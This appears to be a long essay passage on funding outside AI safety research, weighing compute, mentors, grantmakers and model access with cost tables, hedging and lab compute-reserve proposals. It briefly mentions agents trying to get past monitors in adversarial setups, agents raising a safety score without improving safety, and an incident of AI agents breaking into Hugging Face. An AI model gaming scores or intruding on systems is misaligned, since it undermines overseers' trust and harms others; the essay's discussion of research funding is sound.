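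Forethought argues that research can often progress without experiments near the frontier's scale. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so anyone could run fewer of these experiments over the past ten years. If they were essential, progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. It adds that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Still, the ceiling described earlier applies to extra labour as much as to extra compute. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, unlimited labour could raise output only about thirtyfold if experiments stayed fixed.

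If AI can do research, compute will probably limit outside safety researchers less than it limits the labs, because most published safety results did not need a frontier model. A group that studies small open models could run many agents before the cost of experiments became a serious problem, but one that studies pretraining, or reinforcement learning on large models, would run short of compute almost at once, and cheap agents would make the shortage worse.

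### Who judges the results?

Someone would also have to decide what the agents work on and whether to believe their results. The hiring managers and research leads whom MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected automation to make this judgement more valuable. Most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would value people who can start new lines of research more highly, as AI took over more of the routine experiments.

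A result from Chen and colleagues appears to contradict this. Agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that started from experienced researchers' ideas. But people had already chosen the faults and checked the benchmarks, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. Designing these measures also takes experience, so a group with plenty of agents may still be short of the same senior people.

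Checking AI agents' research can cost more than producing it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the researchers who ran the study of unpublished papers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. At $150 an hour, that is at least $15,000, whereas each of the two main runs used less than $1,500 in model credits. The researchers wanted to know why the agents failed, which takes longer than an ordinary review. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, spent far less time verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them.

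Whether compute becomes the main limit depends on which experience is typical. In the fixed-recipe example, the mentor could guide 10 projects and the group had enough compute for 12. Replacing all the researchers with agents would leave the group at 10. If agents' work took the mentor 50% longer to supervise, the total would fall to between six and seven. If better automatic checks halved the mentor's time per project, the mentor could guide 20, but the group would have enough compute for only 12.

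AI as Normal Technology makes a similar point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up only part of a process. If agents did 80% of the work on a project a hundred times faster and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish less than five times faster.

### The case for billions of dollars of AI labour

Some people think outsiders could eventually spend billions of dollars on AI labour for safety work. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss how AI that could truly replace staff would remove the hiring difficulties that make organisations hard to expand. A philanthropist could then assign AI researchers to neglected subjects such as interpretability, information security and defence against biological attacks.

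At $22 an hour, $1 billion would buy about 45 million hours of agents' work, including their experiments. It would take 23,000 people a year to work that many hours, around 16 times the 1,400 people that Abramovitch assumed were working on AI safety. A nonprofit with $1 million could buy as many hours of agents' work as about 23 full-time researchers do in a year, but could hire fewer than seven researchers for a year at $150,000 each.

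Hours of AI research work would help outsiders only if they had models nearly as good as those the labs use, without safeguards that block the research. They would also need tasks that agents can do with little help, and people able to judge the results. MacAskill himself worries that expanding philanthropy may depend on learning from one real-world attempt after another, which extra thinking cannot speed up.

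Judging the results could be the hardest condition to meet. A billion dollars would pay for about 56,000 projects the size of the one in Wen and colleagues. If a senior researcher could properly check 50 projects a year, the field would need over 1,100 senior researchers just to check these within a year. If the average project instead cost $1 million, mostly for experiments, 20 researchers might be enough, though larger projects would presumably take longer to check. Spending a billion dollars therefore makes more sense for expensive experiments, or for work that computers can check, than for a large number of small papers.

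One proposal is for funders to increase grants in stages. A team might start with $5 million, including $3 million for compute. If it showed that more spending kept improving an agreed measure of safety, it would receive $14 million and then $108 million. Compute would rise from 60% of the grant to 93%. This approach might suit systems that monitor AI agents for misbehaviour, because one group of agents can try to get past a monitor while another improves it, and the success rate provides a score. But the agents might raise the score without making anything safer, as some did in both published projects.

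Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* accepts that AI can't fully replace people, but argues that it can already do enough to be worth paying for now. The results so far support this for problems where solutions can be scored reliably, but they don't support handing whole research programmes over to AI.

### When could compute become the main limit?

Compute would become the main limit for outside researchers if agents could do most junior work, senior people could check the results faster than groups could pay to produce them, and the necessary models were available. Budgets would also have to lag behind the need for compute, since a funder that saw the change coming could raise them.

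For problems with a good benchmark, agents can already do much of the research. Few groups would notice the cost of one search, but running an $18,000 search every week would cost about $940,000 a year, nearly the whole compute budget of the 20-person nonprofit described earlier. Compute could therefore become the main limit for groups that do this kind of work in 2027, if they have enough good benchmarks, and sooner for those whose experiments need large models.

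Open-ended research will probably take longer. METR estimates the budget above which people make more progress than agents for the same money, counting both labour and experiments. In its training-speed contest, this was at most about $3,000. For agents to match people on the $87,500 project in the example, that figure would have to grow about 29-fold, or nearly five doublings. If it doubled every four months from July 2026, agents would get there in early 2028, or in the spring of 2027 if it doubled every two months. Nobody has measured the rate, and a contest with a clear score is easier for agents than most safety research.

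Employers' expectations point to a similar or later date. MATS Research's interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall sometime between late 2027 and late 2030, though they said this before this year's models came out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so funders may not notice at once when agents become good enough.

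They could watch for it by repeating the test with unpublished papers, this time on safety research and with the newest models. Kirgis and colleagues already plan to try more papers and stronger models. If the original authors began to accept a good share of the agents' work, and could review it in a day or two, a safety group with a few senior researchers could use far more compute than it can today.

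## How should philanthropies spend under each answer?

A funder's spending should depend on whether it thinks outside researchers lack compute or mentors. The table lists what to fund under each diagnosis and how that spending could fail.

| What is scarce | What to buy | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Bigger cloud budgets, reserved chips, a shared cluster | Nobody has time to plan the experiments or interpret the results |
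| Mentors | Senior hires, part-time supervision, fellowships | Fellowships add juniors who need mentors themselves |
| Strong projects | Founder searches, small grants to test ideas | Few people apply whom the funder would trust with a large grant |
| Grantmakers | More staff, or money for others to give away | The new grantmakers find little worth funding |
| Model access | Negotiation, better security, work on regulation | The lab refuses |

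A fellowship relieves a shortage of mentors slowly, because its fellows need supervision now and may not supervise anyone else for years. A funder who wants faster results could pay professors or lab researchers to mentor one day a week. If a full-time mentor costs $500,000 a year, that day costs $100,000 a year and covers two projects like the one in the fixed-recipe example.

Trying out founders costs less. Ten grants of $200,000, the smallest Coefficient Giving offers to people starting organisations, would cost $2 million. The funder would then have to stop paying for the ideas that failed.

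The reason to hire grantmakers is to make grants sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money for the field might take years to spend because so few people can assess grants. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Suppose a grantmaker costs $300,000 a year and directs $30 million that would otherwise wait until the following year. The hire is worthwhile if a year's delay would make those grants more than 1% less valuable. A funder that can't hire quickly enough could let trusted researchers give away part of its money, though it would have less control over the results.

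Better access to models costs little compared with chips. A funder could pay a lawyer to negotiate standard terms for a dozen nonprofits, or support advocates for a legal right to test models. Paying for tighter security before a lab asks for it is riskier, since the lab may choose its partners on other grounds, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But gaining access could be worth a lot. *Model access for third parties* argues that equal access would let outsiders direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour.

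### One budget, two projects

Suppose a researcher-year costs $200,000, a more generous figure than the $150,000 used so far, a mentor-year $500,000 and a GPU-hour $2.50. The project in the fixed-recipe example then costs:

(0.5 × $200,000) + (0.1 × $500,000) + (5,000 × $2.50) = $162,500

Compute makes up 8% of the project's total cost. If the project instead needs 500,000 GPU-hours, enough for 25 pretraining runs like those in Tice and colleagues, it costs $1.4 million, and compute makes up 89% of that.

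The price of $2.50 is now a little low. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53, well above what customers paid in completed rentals. Amazon lists reserved blocks of H100s at $5.97 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated this October).

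| Price per GPU-hour | Small project | Compute share | Large project | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $162,500 | 8% | $1.40 million | 89% |
| $2.95 | $164,750 | 9% | $1.63 million | 91% |
| $3.53 | $167,650 | 11% | $1.92 million | 92% |
| $5.97 | $179,850 | 17% | $3.14 million | 95% |

Even at Amazon's price, the small project costs only 11% more than at $2.50. Doubling its compute at $2.50 would add $12,500, a twelfth of what the people cost. If the team says it needs the extra hours, the funder should probably pay for them, since almost any project worth $150,000 of people's time is worth another $12,500.

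A group short of mentors may also need more compute, but only after it has more mentoring. In the fixed-recipe example, spending another $500,000 on compute would add no projects, while spending it on a second mentor would add two. With that mentor in place, $100,000 would buy the 40,000 extra GPU-hours needed to finish 20 projects. That is eight more than the group could finish without the extra compute, at $12,500 each.

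At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a funder with $10 million can pay for 61 small projects or seven large ones. The large ones make sense only if each is worth about nine small ones, or about ten at the November price. The funder therefore has to judge individual experiments, and a general view about whether the field lacks compute won't help much.

A shortage of mentors can strengthen the case for large projects. A million dollars spent on small projects uses about 0.6 of a mentor-year, compared with 0.07 for large ones. Large training runs need more people than the recipe allows for, but even if each took two researcher-years and half a mentor-year, a million dollars would use only about 0.25 of a mentor-year. A funder with plenty of money but few experienced research supervisors might therefore favour expensive experiments, provided they answer important questions.

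Some sceptics would give almost no philanthropic money to experiments, because they doubt that experiments can solve the hardest alignment problems and because the labs already run so many. The first objection goes well beyond compute, but the second can help funders choose projects. An outside funder gets more for its money from an experiment that no lab has a reason to run, or whose results a lab might not publish. It can also limit its losses by paying $125,000 for a pilot with a tenth of the compute before funding the rest.

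### Cash, shared clusters and donated chips

A funder that decides to support compute can give cash, run a cluster for several groups, or ask a company to donate chips or model calls.

| | Cash | Shared cluster | Donated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Buys any input | Compute only | Compute only, often from one supplier |
| Price | The group can shop around | Low if the chips stay busy | Free, but the stated value may be inflated |
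| Engineering support | The group has to find its own | Users share the operator's staff | Varies with the donor |
| Ageing hardware | The group can switch chips | The owner keeps the old ones | The donor decides when to upgrade |
| Dependence | On the funder | On the operator and its funder | On a company with its own interests |

Cash is the most flexible form of support, and researchers in the Georgetown survey preferred grants to in-kind help. Cash can also buy much more computing than credits of the same face value. At Amazon's price of $5.97 per H100-hour, $100,000 of credits buys about 16,750 hours. The same hours would cost less than $50,000 from a provider charging $2.95, so a group should prefer $50,000 in cash to $100,000 in Amazon credits if the cheaper chips suit its work. The cheaper chips may not be suitable, because some low-priced providers are less reliable or have slower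 connections between machines.

It is also unclear how much computing Nvidia's pledge of $50 million a year would provide. At $2.95 an hour, it would keep about 1,900 H100s running, but at Amazon's price only about 960. British researchers should therefore ask for a number of GPU-hours instead of a dollar amount.

Donated model calls can also come with usage restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) noted that Anthropic gave safety researchers free credits but held them to the same usage policies as other customers.

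The main weakness of cash is that chips may be unavailable when a group needs them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, because customers who had chips were keeping them. A group with two weeks to test an unreleased model can't wait for chips to become available. Reserved capacity solves this, but the buyer pays for every hour, used or not. If a funder signed a one-year contract in March at the going rate of $2.35 an hour, its grantees would need to use 80% of the hours for the contract to cost less than buying only the hours they needed at November's price of $2.95. One small group would struggle to use that many hours, but ten groups sharing the chips might manage it.

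Owning a cluster can be cheaper still, but staffing and idle time can reduce or erase the savings. Khandelwal and colleagues put the five-year cost of an eight-A100 server at just under $200,000. Ten of them, the size of today's CAIS cluster, would cost about $400,000 a year over five years, or $600,000 with one engineer at $200,000 a year. The cluster is equivalent to 25 H100s, so each H100-hour of computing would cost $2.74 if the cluster were always busy. At 70% use, it would cost $3.91, which is more than renting.

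The engineer may still be worth paying for. If the engineer could bring most users savings like those Khandelwal and colleagues achieved with better software, that would help them more than a second cluster would. With cash grants, ten small groups would each have to find someone with those skills.

Old chips have kept their value better than one might expect. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the H100, released four years earlier, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, up 22% in a month, because companies that couldn't get newer chips were turning to it. That was about 70% of the price of an H200 and half that of a B200, Nvidia's next generation. By late November, according to prices in EconoTimes, it had fallen to 43% of the H200's price and 31% of the B200's, though the two reports may not measure prices in the same way. If new chips become plentiful,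 a charity's old ones could cost more to run than they are worth.

### Hedging against dearer compute

A funder that expects to buy a lot of compute later may have to pay more for it. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *Model access for third parties* suggests that philanthropists who expect to spend most of their money on compute could hedge by investing now in compute or in assets whose prices tend to move with it. If compute became more expensive, those investments should rise in value too.

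A funder that bought AI shares as a hedge would lose money in the same slump that shrank its donors' fortunes, because safety funding already depends on the value of AI companies. Large gifts are likely to come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of frontier AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Effective altruists have seen a fortune disappear before, and Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) notes that the movement is still coming to terms with the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had championed it.

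Suppose a funder has $100 million and expects $50 million more from a donor whose wealth is all in AI shares. In a boom, AI shares rise by 60% and the price of a GPU-hour rises from $2.50 to $3.50. In a slump, the shares fall by 60% and the price drops to $1.50. The table shows how many projects the funder could pay for if it kept its $100 million in cash and if it put half of it into AI shares.

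| Funder's plan | Today | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects, all in cash | 107 | 95 | 133 |
| Large projects, half in AI shares | 107 | 111 | 100 |
| Small projects, all in cash | 923 | 1,075 | 762 |
| Small projects, half in AI shares | 923 | 1,254 | 571 |

For large projects, the hedge keeps the number close to 107 whatever happens. For small projects it makes a bad year worse, because salaries don't fall when AI shares do. A funder should therefore hedge no more than the part of its budget it expects to spend on compute, which is most of the budget for large training projects and less than a tenth for small ones.

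The example also depends on AI shares and GPU prices moving together, which they may not do. Labs buy compute, so a rise in its price can hurt them, as Anthropic's bill for short-term capacity in the third quarter shows. Shares in chipmakers or cloud companies would probably be a better hedge than shares in a lab. A long contract for the compute itself would be better still, though it ties the funder to particular chips. Any of these investments would also give a safety funder a financial interest in the industry its grantees examine.

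### New giving and lab budgets

Philanthropic money for AI safety could grow quickly. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that he expects new giving across all causes to reach "$40-ish billion" a year if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public as planned. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, in which the share sales create $370 billion of philanthropic assets and donors spend 10% of them each year.

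Donors may give far more slowly than Ransohoff assumes. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly as saying that the very rich usually give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion in assets would produce about $4.4 billion in donations a year. If AI safety received a twentieth of the new giving, it would gain $2 billion a year on Ransohoff's assumption and $220 million at Allardice's rate. Coefficient Giving's AI grants alone are on course to exceed $1 billion this year.

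Even the higher forecast, which covers every philanthropic cause, is less than half of the roughly $90 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI are spending on compute, and that spending is growing fast. Philanthropies therefore cannot realistically match the labs' total computing power. Epoch AI also thinks the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, which could make chips harder for philanthropies to rent.

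The labs' safety research is a more realistic comparison. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. The estimate relies on rough labels, and other weeks may have been different. But if research takes between 60% and 73% of the company's compute, the safety share is worth about $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Outside funders could match that sum if AI safety received $2 billion a year of new money, but they would have to spend most of the money on compute, leaving much less for salaries.

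More money still wouldn't buy a lab's unreleased models, its training records or the power to change how it trains the next model. But philanthropies can pay for people whom the public trusts to examine the models and how they were trained. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse what happened. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million the previous November, which is about what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in eight hours.

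### Reserving lab compute for safety

Since philanthropies can't match the labs' computing power, some people want the labs to set aside part of it for safety research. OpenAI's 20% pledge was an early attempt. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that after Jan Leike complained, Sam Altman reaffirmed the pledge, promising at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety. That went further than the original, which covered only compute secured by mid-2023.

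Later proposals would rely less on companies' promises. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. According to Gan, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. IFP, a Washington think tank, would encourage labs to move compute and staff towards safety or useful applications once automated AI research passed a risk threshold. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September includes none of these measures, and Gan points out that it reserves no compute for safety research.

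Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled what a reserve would cost and who should give it up. In the model, a lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, while AI advances over 18 months from automating coding to outperforming top experts at everything. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the risk of losing control of AI. With *s* as the share of compute for safety, knowledge grows at this multiple of its normal rate:

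y(s) = ½ + ½√(s ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. For example, the lab learns from watching its deployed models. Compute spent on the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

If *i* is the customers' share, taking compute from them costs this fraction of the services they would have received during the 18 months:

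cost = 1 − √(i ÷ 45%)

A regulator that accepted a loss of 11.5% could cut the customers' share to about 35% and raise the safety share to about 15%. This would speed up learning by 36% and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early would lower the probability to 51%, because what is learned early reduces the risk from everything that follows. If the starting risk is 25%, early safety work would lower it to 14%.

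These probabilities are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose how productive safety research would be partly to fit that scenario. The model is more useful for deciding whether compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research delays both better models and the day when the lab can turn its research chips over to customers. If customers could use those chips at once, the lab would lose a lot by waiting, so it does better to take compute from customers now. If they couldn't, or if research already uses most of the compute, slowing capability research is the better choice. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that, on those figures, the compute should come from capability research.

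The model covers one lab's own safety work and doesn't include outside researchers. They would gain indirectly if the lab published more findings or released tools such as Gemma Scope. But they could also lose colleagues, because a lab that tripled its safety compute would need more staff to use it and would probably recruit from the small group of senior researchers who now supervise work elsewhere.

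Outsiders would gain much more if a rule set aside part of the reserve for them. One per cent of Anthropic's research compute at the end of 2025 was about 7,100 H100e, nearly 300 times the size of the CAIS cluster. Renting that much would cost about $185 million a year at November prices. The rule would also ease the shortage of access to models if outsiders could run the lab's models on this compute. Someone independent of the lab would have to choose the projects.

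An auditor would also have to check that the lab kept its promise. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Dean and Larsen (2026), proposes that companies log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Work that improved capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. In their example, 64% of compute goes to capability research and only 4% to other research. They think strong auditing could limit errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, an audit might not be able to confirm that a lab had set aside a small reserve. An allocation for outsiders might be easier to check, because they could report how many GPU-hours they had received.

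### Cheap tests for a funder

Before buying a cluster, a funder could run a simpler version of the compute-or-cash survey by letting grantees choose between $100,000 of compute and $100,000 in cash. A group can usually turn cash into compute, so it should choose the cash unless the funder's chips are cheaper or easier to get. If many groups chose compute, the likely reasons would be trouble finding chips or getting large cloud bills approved. The funder could fix either problem without giving more money.

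To learn how much groups value compute itself, the funder could offer each group a choice between $100,000 in cash and a larger amount of compute, randomly set at $150,000 or $200,000. A group that planned to spend most of the money on chips would take the compute, while one that badly needed an engineer would still take the cash. If 40 groups received the same offer, the margin of error on the share choosing compute would be about 15 percentage points, enough to tell a clear majority from a small minority. The funder would have made most of these grants anyway, so the experiment would mainly require extra staff time.

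An even easier test would be to watch how groups spend a little extra money. A funder could add 10% to ten small grants, with no conditions, and look at the accounts a year later. That would cost $162,500, the price of one small project. Groups might spend a small sum differently from a large one, but if most of the extra money went on GPU-hours, the funder would know that its usual budgets were too tight.

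The owner of a shared cluster could test demand by giving every user a modest cash grant and charging $1 per GPU-hour, well below the cost of providing the computing. Users could keep whatever they didn't spend for other research costs. If use fell by four-fifths, it would mean that most of the earlier jobs had been worth less to the researchers than $1 per GPU-hour.

None of these tests would find the teams that never propose large experiments because they expect a refusal. To find them, a funder could announce a call open only to projects that need at least 100,000 GPU-hours, and promise to consider covering the full cost. Reviewers could then count the proposals from teams able to carry them out. Thirty good proposals would be strong evidence of hidden demand, while three would suggest that the field lacks teams for this kind of work. The funder would have to run the call more than once,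 though, to give teams time to form.

A funder could test the other diagnoses just as cheaply. It could pay experienced researchers to spend ten hours reviewing each of 50 proposals that its staff had rejected quickly or never read. At $150 an hour, that would cost $75,000. If the reviewers wanted to fund 15 of them, hiring more grantmakers would look like a good investment. To test whether mentors are scarce, the funder could advertise paid supervisory work for one day a week and see whether anyone suitable applied.

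Limited access may be the easiest explanation to test. If an evaluator says a lab's usage cap is too tight, a funder can offer in writing to buy the extra capacity from the lab at full market price. If the lab accepts, the evaluator was short of money for compute. If it refuses, a bigger compute budget won't help.
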